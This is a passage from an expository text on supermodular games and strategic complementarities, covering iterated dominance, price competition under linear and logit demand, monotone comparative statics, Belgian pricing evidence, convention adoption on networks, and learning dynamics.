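| 1 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 4.125 |
| 3 | 3.9375 | 4.03125 |

Each round divides the width of the range by four, so 4 is the only price that survives every round. When both firms charge 4, each sells 8 units and earns 32. Each would earn 36 if both charged 6, so the only equilibrium is not the firms' best outcome.

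Now suppose firm 1's unit cost rises from 0 to 3. Its best response becomes (18 + p₂)/4, while firm 2's stays the same, and the equilibrium prices become 5.6 and 4.4. Both prices rise although only firm 1's cost has changed. If firm 2 had kept its price at 4, firm 1 would have charged 5.5. The additional 0.1 is firm 1's response to firm 2's price increase. Firm 1's profit falls from 32 to 13.52, and firm 2's rises from 32 to 38.72.

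### What survives elimination

The example illustrates Theorem 5 of Milgrom and Roberts, which they call the key to the rest of their analysis. An action is strongly dominated if some other action gives the player a higher payoff whatever the others do. Iterated elimination deletes every player's strongly dominated actions, then deletes any that have become dominated now that the others have fewer options, and so on. According to the theorem, each player in a supermodular game has a largest and a smallest action that survive every round. The players' largest surviving actions together form a pure Nash equilibrium, and so do their smallest.

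The proof first shows how much a single round removes. Suppose all remaining profiles lie between a low profile L and a high profile H. Let b be player n's largest best response to H, and let a be an action that is not at or below b. Then for every profile x between L and H,

fₙ(a, x₋ₙ) − fₙ(a ∧ b, x₋ₙ) ≤ fₙ(a, H₋ₙ) − fₙ(a ∧ b, H₋ₙ), by increasing differences;

fₙ(a, H₋ₙ) − fₙ(a ∧ b, H₋ₙ) ≤ fₙ(a ∨ b, H₋ₙ) − fₙ(b, H₋ₙ), by supermodularity in n's own action;

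fₙ(a ∨ b, H₋ₙ) − fₙ(b, H₋ₙ) < 0, because a ∨ b is above b, the largest best response.

So a does worse than a ∧ b whatever the others might still do, and elimination removes it. For prices, a ∧ b is b, so every price above 4.5 does worse than 4.5. The same argument with the order reversed removes any action that is not at or above the smallest best response to L.

Let H⁰ and L⁰ be the highest and lowest profiles in the game. Let H¹ consist of each player's largest best response to H⁰, let H² consist of each player's largest best response to H¹, and so on. Define L¹, L² and so on in the same way, using smallest best responses. After k rounds of elimination, every remaining profile lies between Lᵏ and Hᵏ. Since H¹ ≤ H⁰ and best responses rise with the others' actions, H² ≤ H¹, and the whole sequence falls. Likewise, the sequence of lower bounds rises. The action sets are complete lattices,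 so both sequences have limits. Each player's action in Hᵏ⁺¹ is a best response to Hᵏ, so by the continuity condition (A2), each player's action in the upper limit is a best response to that limit. The upper limit is therefore an equilibrium, and so is the lower one by the same argument. Elimination never removes an action played in a pure equilibrium, so every pure equilibrium lies between these limits, which are therefore the largest and smallest equilibria.

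The extremal equilibria therefore also bound the predictions of several other solution concepts:

- An action is *rationalizable* if it is a best response to some belief about the others that gives weight only to rationalizable actions.
- In a *mixed equilibrium*, players may randomise, but only among best responses.
- In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator draws a profile at random and privately recommends to each player their part of it, and nobody gains by disobeying.

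Suppose elimination removes an action that one of these concepts allows, and consider the first round in which this happens. When that round begins, all the actions that the concept allows the other players are still present. Some alternative therefore gives the player a higher payoff than the removed action against every combination of those actions, and so against any probability mix of them. The player would switch to the alternative, so the concept could not have allowed the removed action.

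The theorem is more informative when its bounds are closer together. For the partners, the smallest equilibrium is the lowest possible profile and the largest is the highest, so the bounds exclude nothing.

### Dominance solvability and a test for uniqueness

If a supermodular game has only one pure equilibrium, the upper and lower bounds coincide, so elimination leaves each player one action and the game is dominance-solvable. It therefore has no other equilibria, including in mixed or correlated strategies. In other games, a unique equilibrium does not guarantee dominance solvability. Matching pennies has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players choose each side half the time, but elimination removes nothing.

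This matters because Nash equilibrium assumes that players correctly anticipate one another. Milgrom and Roberts point out that people play some games without precedent and among strangers, where there is little reason to expect correct forecasts. In a dominance-solvable game, players can reach the equilibrium without such forecasts, provided they know the payoffs and can count on one another to reason as the two firms did. A few rounds of this reasoning may be enough, since three bring the firms within 0.07 of the equilibrium price. Firms that instead learn from experience also reach the equilibrium, as the next section explains.

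In a symmetric game, the extremal equilibria are symmetric, so the equilibrium is unique if there is only one symmetric pure equilibrium. For the two firms, a symmetric equilibrium price must solve p = (12 + p)/4, and the only solution is p = 4. Milgrom and Roberts use the same argument for their arms race. When two countries are equally armed, the benefit of getting slightly ahead does not depend on how many weapons they both have. If building faster raises the marginal cost of weapons, that cost equals the benefit at only one rate of building.

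For firms that differ, they use a *dominant-diagonal condition*. Suppose that each player chooses a single number and payoffs are smooth. The condition is that, for every player n and at every profile,

∂²fₙ/∂xₙ² + Σₘ≠ₙ ∂²fₙ/∂xₙ∂xₘ < 0.

The first term measures how quickly a player's marginal payoff falls as they raise their own action, and the sum measures how quickly it rises as the others raise theirs. Under the condition, a player's marginal payoff falls when all players raise their actions by the same amount.

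To see why this rules out a second equilibrium, suppose there were several, so that the largest, y, differs from the smallest, z. Let n be the player with the widest gap, d, between the two. Along the straight line from z to y, player n's action rises by d and nobody else's rises by more. Because the cross-derivatives are at least zero, the change in n's marginal payoff is at most d times the average of the left-hand side of the condition along the line. That average is negative, so n's marginal payoff is lower at y than at z. But n's action at z is below its upper limit, so the marginal payoff there cannot be positive, or n would raise the action. At y, n's action is above its lower limit, so the marginal payoff there cannot be negative. The marginal payoff therefore cannot be lower at y than at z, which is a contradiction.

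In the price game, the two terms are −4 and 1. More generally, suppose a firm loses b customers for each unit it adds to its price and gains g customers in total when all its rivals add one unit to theirs. With linear demand and constant unit costs, the condition becomes g < 2b. If demand for a firm's product falls when all firms raise their prices by the same amount, then g < b, which is stronger than the condition requires.

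### Taking logarithms

According to Milgrom and Roberts, linear demand is the only commonly studied form of demand for which profits themselves have increasing differences. Suppose instead that demand follows the *logit* model, a standard description of buyers who each choose one product. There are two firms with no costs, total demand is one unit, and firm 1's share of buyers is 1/(1 + e^(p₁ − p₂)). The table shows the effect of raising firm 1's price from 3 to 4.

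| Rival's price | Profit at 3 | Profit at 4 | Change in profit | Change in log profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.19 | −0.17 | −0.63 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.48 | −0.33 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.08 | −0.42 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 2.00 | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| 5 | 2.64 | 2.92 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

The change in profit falls at first, so profit does not have increasing differences. When the rival's price goes from 1 to 2, firm 1 gains customers, so raising a price that is already too high drives away more of them than before. The change in log profit rises all the way down the column.

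Taking logarithms of profits preserves their ranking, so it does not change the best responses or the pure equilibria. It also does not affect iterated elimination, which only compares payoffs from pure actions. So if the game with log profits is supermodular, the bounds apply to the original game, including its mixed equilibria.

For a firm with constant unit cost cₙ, log profit is log(pₙ − cₙ) + log Dₙ(p), where Dₙ is the firm's demand. Rivals' prices enter only the second term, so the condition is

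∂² log Dₙ / ∂pₙ∂pₘ ≥ 0 for every rival m.

Equivalently, the elasticity of the firm's demand (the percentage of sales it loses when it raises its price by 1%) must not increase when rivals raise their prices. In the general logit model, firm n's share sₙ is proportional to kₙe^(−λpₙ), where kₙ reflects the product's appeal and λ how sensitive buyers are to price. The cross-derivative is then λ²sₙsₘ, which is positive.

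The dominant-diagonal condition also holds. If all prices rise by the same amount, logit shares stay the same, so the second derivatives of log Dₙ sum to zero. The other term, log(pₙ − cₙ), contributes −1/(pₙ − cₙ)², so the total is negative. Milgrom and Roberts obtain the same result for demand with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), using the logarithm of price as the action. Price games with logit or CES demand are therefore dominance-solvable, and an increase in one firm's cost raises every firm's price. Taking logarithms also makes Jennifer Reinganum's model of firms racing to patent an invention supermodular, which it is not in its original form.

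### Conditions on signs alone

Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, dispensed with the search for a suitable transformation. They replaced increasing differences with *single crossing*, which constrains only the sign of a gain. For x′ > x and t′ > t,

if f(x′, t) ≥ f(x, t), then f(x′, t′) ≥ f(x, t′),

and the same must hold with strict inequalities. An increase in action that was worthwhile before must remain worthwhile. In the logit table, the change in profit satisfies this even without logarithms, since it goes from negative to positive and never back. Similarly, they weakened supermodularity to *quasi-supermodularity*, which requires that if f(x) ≥ f(x ∧ y), then f(x ∨ y) ≥ f(y), again with a strict version.

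Together, the two conditions are necessary and sufficient for the set of best choices to rise with the parameter t, whatever the set of available actions. Single crossing is necessary because, if it fails for some pair of actions and those two are the only ones available, a higher t can lead the player to switch from the higher action to the lower one. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019) notes that games that meet only the ordinal conditions keep the structural properties of supermodular games.

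Single crossing is stricter than necessary if the player can choose anything in an interval. Suppose actions 1, 2 and 3 earn 0, 3 and 1 when t is low, and 2, 4 and 1 when t is high. Action 3 earns more than action 1 when t is low but less when t is high, so single crossing fails. But action 2 is best in both cases, so the comparison between 1 and 3 doesn't affect the player's choice. John Quah and Bruno Strulovici's *interval dominance order*, from 2009, therefore requires a higher action to keep its advantage over a lower one as t rises only if the higher action was at least as good as everything in between. Vives and Vravosinos report that Joel Sobel extended the main results on supermodular games to games defined by this weaker order.

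Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, relax the conditions in another way. Milgrom and Shannon's theorem covers every value of a parameter, but economists often compare only two cases, such as a monopolist's choice and a social planner's. For these comparisons, Amir and Rietzke weaken the conditions by constructing a third problem that lies between the two.

Vives and Vravosinos note that the weaker conditions, quasi-supermodularity and single crossing, have no simple derivative test, and that adding two functions that satisfy them can produce one that does not. Suppose the logit firm also has some loyal customers who will pay either 3 or 4, and who are a quarter as numerous as the buyers in the contested market. Charging them 4 instead of 3 adds 0.25 to profit, whatever the rival does. The total gain from the higher price is 0.08, −0.08, −0.17, 0.06 and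 0.53 when the rival charges 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively. A firm choosing between 3 and 4 therefore charges 4 if the rival charges 1, 3 if the rival charges 2 or 3, and 4 if the rival charges 4 or 5. Each part of its profit satisfies single crossing, but the sum does not. By contrast, sums of functions with increasing differences also have increasing differences, and so do averages. This matters whenever a player is uncertain about what others will do, because expected payoffs are averages.

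### Price games without a lattice or smooth demand

Even these weaker conditions assume that actions form a lattice, and randomised actions often do not. Suppose a firm sets its price and its advertising either low (0) or high (1). Lottery A gives (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal chances, and lottery B gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chances. One lottery ranks above another if it has at least as high an expected value for every function that rises with the actions. Two other equal-chance lotteries rank below both A and B: C, which gives (0, 0) or (1, 0), and D, which gives (0, 0) or (0, 1). Neither C nor D ranks above the other, and no other lottery that ranks above C or D is below both A and B. So A and B have no greatest lower bound, which a lattice requires.

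Che, Kim and Kojima show in *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (2019, revised March 2026) that the theory does not need a lattice. They replace the join of two points with the set of their minimal upper bounds, and the meet with the set of their maximal lower bounds. They call an ordered set in which these are never empty a *pseudo lattice*. For example, among the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3), the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) has two minimal upper bounds, (2, 1) and (1, 2). Any compact set with a largest and a smallest element has the completeness property they need. This includes the set of lotteries over a compact set of actions that has a largest and a smallest element.

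Versions of Milgrom and Shannon's theorem and Tarski's theorem hold for such sets. There is still a largest and a smallest equilibrium. When a parameter rises, the equilibria move up in a weaker sense than the strong set order. Every old equilibrium has a new one at or above it, and every new equilibrium has an old one at or below it.

They also cover price games in which demand jumps. In the original Bertrand model, products are identical and the firm with the lowest price serves the whole market. Suppose a firm's unit cost is 3 and its rival charges 2. The firm earns nothing at a price of either 4 or 10, so 10 is as good as 4. If the rival raises its price to 6, the firm earns a profit at 4 but still earns nothing at 10. This violates the part of single crossing that uses weak inequalities. The strict part still holds, because a higher price that was strictly better remains strictly better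 when the rival raises its price. Che and colleagues show that the strict part is enough for an equilibrium to exist and for costs to move equilibria in the expected direction.

The result applies when each firm picks from a finite list of prices and marginal costs do not fall with output. Demand for a firm's product must not rise with its own price or fall when rivals raise theirs. When rivals charge more, the firm must also keep at least as large a fraction of its customers after a given price rise. This is the earlier condition on log demand, applied only at prices where the firm has customers.

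Suppose two firms with unit cost 3 choose whole-number prices and compete for a single buyer, splitting the sale if they tie. The equilibria are (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 5). If both costs rise to 4, the equilibria become (4, 4), (5, 5) and (6, 6). In general, every equilibrium after a cost increase has prices at least as high as those in some equilibrium before it.

For mixed equilibria, Che and colleagues again assume increasing differences, because averaging payoffs over opponents' mixed strategies preserves it. They prove that the largest and smallest of all equilibria, mixed ones included, are pure. Milgrom and Roberts's theorem already implied this for continuous payoffs, but the new proof does not require continuity.

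The most novel part of the paper concerns Reinhard Selten's *trembling-hand perfect* equilibria, which are limits of equilibria in games where players must choose every action with at least a tiny probability. Suppose a firm is considering whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it earns 0 and the incumbent earns 2. If it enters, both earn 1 if the incumbent accommodates it and −1 if the incumbent starts a price war. In one equilibrium, the incumbent would start a price war and the other firm stays out. This equilibrium is not perfect, because even a tiny chance of entry makes accommodation strictly better for the incumbent. The game is supermodular if entry and accommodation count as the higher actions, and the imperfect equilibrium is then the smallest one. The bounds from Theorem 5 can therefore include implausible outcomes.

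Che and colleagues prove that a supermodular game always has a pure perfect equilibrium and that its perfect equilibria rise with a parameter in the same weak sense as before. They do not determine when a single largest or smallest perfect equilibrium exists.

He, Sun and Xu (2026), in *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection*, study games in which players have private information, such as their own costs. Single crossing and quasi-supermodularity, which restrict only the signs of payoff differences, were known to guarantee a monotone equilibrium, in which players with higher types, such as higher costs, choose higher actions. He, Sun and Xu construct a game that satisfies both conditions but in which every monotone equilibrium involves weakly dominated actions, meaning actions for which some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. Increasing differences and supermodularity,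 which also restrict the sizes of payoff differences, guarantee an equilibrium that is both monotone and perfect. He, Sun and Xu prove a similar result for a class of price games with private information.

### Where price competition fails the conditions

Loyal customers can cause more trouble than in the logit example. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost and charge whole-number prices from 1 to 10. Each has ten loyal customers who will pay any of these prices, and ten other shoppers buy from whichever firm is cheaper, splitting equally if prices tie. If the rival charges 9, the best response is to charge 8 and earn 160. If the rival charges 5, undercutting earns at most 80, so it is better to charge 10 and earn 100 from the loyal customers alone. The best response is therefore higher against the lower price. The game has no pure equilibrium because the firms undercut each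 other until one gives up on the shoppers and returns to 10, and then the other raises its price to 9.

A price game can also have a unique equilibrium when it fails the conditions. In an example from Vives and Vravosinos, each firm sells several products under logit demand, and its profit is neither supermodular nor log-supermodular in its own prices. Prices are still complements between firms, best responses rise with rivals' prices, and the equilibrium is unique.

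### Evidence from Belgian manufacturers

It is hard to establish whether real firms raise their prices in response to their rivals, because prices in an industry may move together when costs do, and because each firm's price affects its rivals' prices and vice versa. Amiti, Itskhoki and Konings (2018), in *International Shocks, Variable Markups and Domestic Prices*, address this using 64,823 annual price changes for individual products of Belgian manufacturers from 1995 to 2007. They relate each price change to the change in the firm's own marginal cost and the average change in its competitors' prices, weighted by market share and including foreign competitors.

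To separate cause from coincidence, Amiti and colleagues use cost changes that differ between firms. Firms in the same industry import materials from different countries, so changes in import prices affect some firms' costs more than others'. For foreign competitors, they use exchange rates and the prices that eurozone firms charge outside Belgium.

| Firms | Price response to a 10% rise in own cost | Price response to a 10% rise in rivals' prices |
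|---|---|---|
| All | 6.5% | 4.8% |
| Fewer than 100 employees | 9.7% | −0.5% |
| 100 employees or more | 4.8% | 6.5% |

The results vary somewhat with the method, and Amiti and colleagues summarise the average responses as about 6% and 4%. Small firms pass on their own costs almost in full and seem to ignore their rivals, while large firms respond strongly to their rivals. Although small firms make up about three quarters of the observations, large firms account for more than 60% of sales.

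CES demand can account for this contrast. Rivals' prices affect the elasticity of a firm's demand only through the firm's own market share, so a firm with a tiny share faces an almost constant elasticity and charges an almost constant markup over cost. The evidence that small firms do not respond is weaker than the evidence that large firms do, because the margin of error for small firms allows a response of up to about 3%. The estimated difference between the two groups is clear when large firms are those with a market share above 2%, but it is not statistically significant when they are the top fifth of an industry by sales.

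The study measures the slope of firms' best responses, not whether their profits have increasing differences. If, at all prices, each firm responded to a change in its rivals' prices with a smaller percentage change in its own, there could be only one equilibrium, by the same widest-gap argument as before. The estimated responses are smaller than one for one, but they describe only the prices that Belgian firms charged.

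The multiplier from Cooper and John's model also applies to prices. If all costs rise by 10%, the average firm would raise its price by about 6% with rivals' prices unchanged. It also raises its price by 0.4% for each 1% rise in rivals' prices, so the total increase is 6/(1 − 0.4) = 10%. Firms therefore pass on the whole cost increase, although each would pass on little more than half of an increase it faced alone.

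## Adopting a convention on a network: stability when players adjust over time

The game between the two firms in the previous section had one equilibrium. Games in which people choose a convention, such as a file format or a messaging app, often have several, and which one the players reach can depend on where they start and who moves first. In *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, Neary (2026) works out how the outcome depends on both, and illustrates his results with six players on a network.

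Each player chooses convention a or b, with b as the higher action. A player earns 0.6 for each neighbour matched on a, 0.4 for each neighbour matched on b, and nothing for a mismatch. If a share s of a player's neighbours choose b, b earns 0.4s per neighbour and a earns 0.6(1 − s), so b is better exactly when s is above 0.6. The gain from choosing b grows as more neighbours choose it, so the game is supermodular. Players 1, 6, 2, 4 and 5 form a line in that order, and player 3 is attached to player 2.

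| Player | Neighbours | Prefers b when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 chooses b |
| 2 | 3, 4, 6 | at least two of them choose b |
| 3 | 2 | 2 chooses b |
| 4 | 2, 5 | both choose b |
| 5 | 4 | 4 chooses b |
| 6 | 1, 2 | both choose b |

We write a profile as the set of players who choose b. The game has four equilibria: the empty set, {2, 3, 4, 5}, {1, 2, 3, 6} and the set of all six players. There are no others, because no one chooses b in equilibrium unless player 2 does, and player 2 needs at least two of players 3, 4 and 6 to choose b. Player 3 always makes the same choice as player 2, so an equilibrium in which anyone chooses b must also include players 4 and 5, players 1 and 6, or all four. Everyone earns a third less when all choose b than when all choose a, so the largest equilibrium is not the best one.

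The equilibria {2, 3, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 3, 6} are unranked. Their componentwise minimum is {2, 3}, the set of players who choose b in both. This is not an equilibrium, because only one of player 2's three neighbours chooses b. Player 2 therefore switches to a, and then player 3 does too. This leaves the empty set, which is the greatest equilibrium below the two. Neary proves that if players start from the minimum of any two equilibria and switch from b to a one at a time, they always stop at the greatest equilibrium below both. Starting from the maximum and letting players adopt b leads to the least equilibrium above both.

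### Adjusting in one direction at a time

In what Neary calls *contagion up*, players switch from a to b one at a time, and only if they would gain by it. Starting from a profile x, the process stops when no player still at a would gain by switching, and the profile it reaches is written U(x). *Contagion down* allows only switches from b to a and stops at D(x). Neary uses the two processes to study players who can switch in both directions, and does not think that people behave as either process describes.

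The order in which players revise does not affect U(x), because someone who wants to adopt b still wants to after others have adopted it. A higher starting point also never leads to a lower result. If x ≤ y, then U(x) ≤ U(y), because every adoption that is worthwhile on the way up from x either has already happened at y or becomes worthwhile on the way up from y. The same holds for D.

Suppose players 2, 4, 5 and 6 start with b, and players 1 and 3 start with a. In contagion up, players 1 and 3 adopt b because their only neighbours use it, so all six players end up with b. In contagion down, player 6 switches to a because player 1 uses a. Player 2 then has only one neighbour using b and also switches, followed by players 4 and 5, so everyone ends up with a.

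Each process happened to stop at an equilibrium in this case. If only player 2 starts with b, however, contagion up adds player 3 and stops at {2, 3}, which is not an equilibrium. Running contagion down from there leads to the empty set, which is. One run in each direction is always enough:

- After contagion down, nobody who chooses b wants to leave it. Now let players adopt b. Each adoption makes b more attractive to the others, so those who already chose b still do not want to leave. The new adopters have just gained by switching, and later adoptions only add to their reasons for staying. Once nobody else wants to adopt b, nobody wants to move in either direction, so U(D(x)) is an equilibrium.
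- By the same argument with the directions reversed, D(U(x)) is an equilibrium.
- The two are ranked. Since D(x) ≤ x, it follows that U(D(x)) ≤ U(x). Applying D to both sides preserves the order and leaves the left side as it is, because the left side is an equilibrium. So U(D(x)) ≤ D(U(x)).

These are also the lowest and highest equilibria that players can reach from x if they revise one at a time, in any order and in either direction. Players who choose b in D(x) would keep it even if they were the only ones choosing it, so play that starts at x never drops below D(x). Any equilibrium z that players reach therefore satisfies z ≥ D(x), and hence z = U(z) ≥ U(D(x)). Similarly, z ≤ D(U(x)). Players can reach both bounds, because a run down followed by a run up is a sequence of best responses, and so is a run up followed by a run down. Neary calls the range of equilibria between the two bounds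 the *equilibrium envelope* of x.

Starting from {2, 4, 5, 6}, the envelope contains all four equilibria, but players can reach only three of them. They reach {2, 3, 4, 5} if player 3 adopts b and player 6 then leaves it. They cannot reach {1, 2, 3, 6}, because players 4 and 5 would have to leave b, and neither will until player 2 does. While player 4 still chooses b, player 2 leaves only if players 3 and 6 both choose a. From then on, all three stay with a, because players 3 and 6 will not return to b without player 2, and player 2 will not return without at least one of them.

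Three players want to revise at {2, 4, 5, 6}, and a great deal depends on which of them goes first.

| First player to revise | Switches to | Lowest reachable equilibrium | Highest reachable equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | all six | all six |
| 3 | b | {2, 3, 4, 5} | all six |
| 6 | a | none | {2, 3, 4, 5} |

The envelope never widens, even if several players revise at once. If some players respond to x and the new profile is y, then D(x) ≤ y. Applying D again gives D(x) ≤ D(y), and so U(D(x)) ≤ U(D(y)), which means the lower end can only rise. The same argument with the order reversed shows that the upper end can only fall. Each time the envelope shrinks, its two ends differ in at least one fewer player's action, so in a game with n players it can shrink at most n times.

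Neary proves his results for games with two actions. He notes that all but one of them extend to games in which each player's actions form a chain and best responses are unique, with a mild qualification in one case. The exception is a theorem that, for any two ranked equilibria, some starting profile's envelope is exactly the range between them. One can find such a profile by starting at the upper equilibrium and switching players from b to a one at a time, keeping a switch only if contagion up would still restore the upper equilibrium. Whether the theorem holds with three or more actions is an open question.

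### Learning rules in general

Neary's players respond to what others are currently doing. Economists call this best-response dynamics when every player does it in every round, and Augustin Cournot used it in 1838 to study competing producers. Milgrom and Roberts find the rule too specific and too foolish, since players can make the same predictable mistake round after round without noticing. In *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, players respond instead to how often the others have chosen each action in the past. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that this rule can also cycle forever in some games. Milgrom and Roberts therefore looked for a property that many learning rules share.

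For two dates T < t, let P(T, t) be the set of profiles played from T up to, but not including, t. Call an action *undominated* against a set of profiles if no single alternative earns more against every profile in the set. A process x(t) is one of **adaptive dynamics** if, for every date T, there is a later date T′ such that for all t ≥ T′,

x(t) lies between the smallest and largest profiles of undominated responses to the interval [inf P(T, t), sup P(T, t)].

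Roughly, players may be slow to learn, but they eventually drop actions that would have done worse than some alternative against everything in the range of recent play. The condition is deliberately weak. If a firm's two rivals charged 2 and 5 on one occasion and 3 and 4 on another, the range also includes the pairs (2, 4) and (3, 5), so the firm may prepare for combinations it has never seen.

By Theorem 8 of Milgrom and Roberts, for any such process and every k, there is a date Tₖ after which play stays between the bounds Lᵏ and Hᵏ from the previous section. Lᵏ is the profile reached after k rounds of smallest best responses starting at the lowest profile, and Hᵏ is the profile reached after k rounds of largest best responses starting at the highest.

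The proof is by induction. The case k = 0 is trivial. Suppose play stays between Lᵏ⁻¹ and Hᵏ⁻¹ after date Tₖ₋₁, and let T = Tₖ₋₁ in the definition. An action that is undominated against a smaller set is also undominated against a larger one, so from some date Tₖ on, players choose within the range of undominated responses to [Lᵏ⁻¹, Hᵏ⁻¹]. The previous section showed that these responses lie between Lᵏ and Hᵏ.

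Since Lᵏ rises to the smallest equilibrium and Hᵏ falls to the largest, these two equilibria bound play in the long run. If the game is finite, play eventually enters the range between them and stays there. The same equilibria bound the outcome of iterated elimination, but learning players need not reason about one another. For example, if the two firms in the table of surviving prices start at prices of 0 and 6 and always respond to each other's last price, they charge 4.5 and 3, then 3.75 and 4.125, and so on towards 4.

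The theorem covers best-response dynamics, fictitious play and Bayesian learning, in which players start with beliefs about the others' strategies and update them by the rules of probability. Time can be discrete or continuous. Players who never stop experimenting violate the condition each time they experiment, but Milgrom and Roberts point out that in a model by Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps, play still ends up within the bounds on dates when nobody experiments. In some models of this kind, players do not know how many opponents they have. They try out strategies and keep whichever does best on average.

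Some sensible behaviour falls outside the definition. If the two firms tacitly agree to keep their prices at 6, each earns 36 per round. Against a rival who always charges 6, a price of 4.5 would earn 40.5, so adaptive players would eventually undercut. The definition leaves no room for players who hold back today to influence what others do tomorrow. (How people in fact learn is a matter for experiments, such as the one on taxes and subsidies described later.)

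### Cycles within the bounds

In the two partners' effort game, the best responses to efforts of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1, 1 and 3, so these bounds exclude nothing. Suppose one partner starts at 0 and the other at 3, and both revise at the same time. Each matches the other's previous effort, so they alternate between (0, 3) and (3, 0) forever, and each partner earns 0 in one round and −5.5 in the next. Under simultaneous revision, ten of the game's sixteen profiles lead to a cycle.

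The convention game can get stuck in a cycle in the same way. If players 1, 2 and 5 start with b, players 3, 4 and 6 start with a, and everyone revises at once, the two groups swap choices at every revision. Every link joins a player in one group to a player in the other, so neighbours never match and everybody earns nothing.

Partners who take turns do not cycle. From (0, 3), play settles at (3, 3) if the first partner revises first and at (0, 0) if the second does. More generally, suppose two players with unique best responses take turns, and the second player's first revision is upward. The first player's next response is then at least as high as their last one, so the second player's next response does not fall either, and so on. If the second player's first revision is downward, later responses never rise. With finitely many actions, play must therefore stop at an equilibrium. With more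 players, taking turns in a fixed order may not lead to an equilibrium, but taking turns at random does in the convention game, because some sequence of at most 2n individual best responses always ends at an equilibrium, and random turns will eventually produce such a sequence.

Even when play cycles, its starting point can narrow down where it goes. *On sequences of iterations of increasing and continuous mappings on complete lattices* (Olszewski, 2021) extends Tarski's theorem to give such bounds when players revise simultaneously. Let xᵏ be the profile after k rounds and let B be the best-response function, which is increasing. The join of all profiles from round k onwards falls as k increases, and its limit s is the upper limit of play. Since each join lies at or above every later profile, applying B to it gives a profile at or above the next join. If B is continuous, then B(s) ≥ s, so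 applying B repeatedly to s produces a rising sequence whose limit is an equilibrium. This equilibrium is the upper bound, and the meets give the lower bound in the same way.

If play again starts at {2, 4, 5, 6} but everyone revises at once, it goes to {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, then to {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, and then alternates between those two. Players 1 and 6 keep switching and never play b at the same time, while the other four have settled on b. The bounds are {2, 3, 4, 5} and the set of all six, a narrower range than Neary's envelope because simultaneous revision is only one of the ways play could unfold.

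In this example, the join and the meet of the cycle were already equilibria. Olszewski shows that this is always so for cycles of length two in two-player games. With more players, the join or the meet may not be an equilibrium, and B must then be applied again. For example, play that starts at {2, 3, 5, 6} alternates between that set and {1, 2, 3, 4}. Their meet is {2, 3}, and best responses from there lead down to the empty set, which is the lower bound. The continuity of B also matters, and continuous payoffs do not guarantee it. In one of Olszewski's examples, the procedure stops at (2, 2), although each player's largest best response there is 3.

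A finite supermodular game with a single equilibrium has no cycles, by Theorem 8. *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities* (Echenique, 2001) proves a kind of converse. If a finite game has unique best responses, one pure equilibrium and no best-response cycles, then best responses are increasing under some order. Such an order always exists if a game has two or more pure equilibria, because one equilibrium can be placed at the bottom, another at the top, and all other profiles left unranked relative to each other. Every profile then lies between the extremal equilibria, so these bounds exclude nothing, and Echenique concludes that complementarity has little predictive power without further structure. However, his order ranks whole profiles and need not come from a ranking of each player's own actions. The bounds are informative when the order has a meaning in the application, as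 it does for prices.

### Starting from above or below

The partners at (0, 3) cycle because one wants to move up and the other down. If nobody wants to move up, play converges. Vives proved this in 1990 for supermodular games with continuous payoffs, as Vives and Vravosinos recount. Suppose that at the starting profile x⁰, everyone's best response is at or below their current action, so x¹ = B(x⁰) ≤ x⁰. Since B is nondecreasing, x² = B(x¹) ≤ B(x⁰) = x¹, and play keeps falling. By continuity, its limit is an equilibrium. If all best responses are at or above current actions, play rises to an equilibrium instead. (When best responses tie, B is the smallest in the first case and the largest in the second.) For example, partners who start at (2, 2) both want to do less, and they fall to (1, 1).

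When best responses are unique, play that descends from x⁰ stops at the highest equilibrium at or below x⁰. If e is any such equilibrium, then e = B(e) ≤ B(x⁰) = x¹, and repeating the argument each round shows that play never falls below e.

This explains how a temporary incentive can have a lasting effect. Suppose the partners are at (0, 0) and an investor offers them a bonus of 1.6 per unit of effort. Their best responses to a partner's effort of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 3, 3 and 3. In the first round both choose 1, and in the second both choose 3. The investor then withdraws the bonus. The best response to 3 is still 3, so the partners stay at (3, 3), where together they earn 7 per round instead of 0. The bonuses cost the investor 12.8 in total. If the bonus had ended after one round, the partners would have stayed at (1, 1). A bonus of 0.6 would have moved them only to (1, 1), however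 long it lasted.

More generally, when a bonus starts, play rises from the old equilibrium to a new one. When the bonus ends, best responses drop or stay the same, so play falls until it meets an equilibrium of the original game. It cannot fall below the equilibrium where it began, but it may return to it. For example, in the one-round version of Peter Diamond's search model that has equilibrium cutoffs of 0, 0.5 and 1, a subsidy of 0.048 raises the cutoff from 0 to about 0.06, and the cutoff returns to 0 once the subsidy ends. A subsidy above about 0.096 would remove both lower equilibria. The government could then stop paying it as soon as the cutoff had passed 0.5, because production would continue to grow without it.

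### Which equilibria survive a disturbance

The interval between the extremal equilibria is stable in every supermodular game, in the sense that adaptive play approaches it from any starting point. An equilibrium is *globally stable* if play converges to it from any starting point. A unique equilibrium is always globally stable, because the interval is then a single point. When there are several equilibria, none is globally stable, since play that starts at one of the others can stay there. An equilibrium may still be *locally stable*, which means that play returns to it after a small disturbance.

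In the search model, a cutoff of 0.51 leads to 0.515, then to about 0.522, and eventually to 1. A cutoff of 0.49 leads down to 0. So 0 and 1 are locally stable and 0.5 is not. According to *On the Existence of Stable Equilibria in Monotone Games*, a locally stable equilibrium exists under very general conditions, but some games of strategic complements have none. In the version of the search model with evenly spread costs, for example, every cutoff is an equilibrium, so after a disturbance play stays at the new cutoff instead of returning to the old one.

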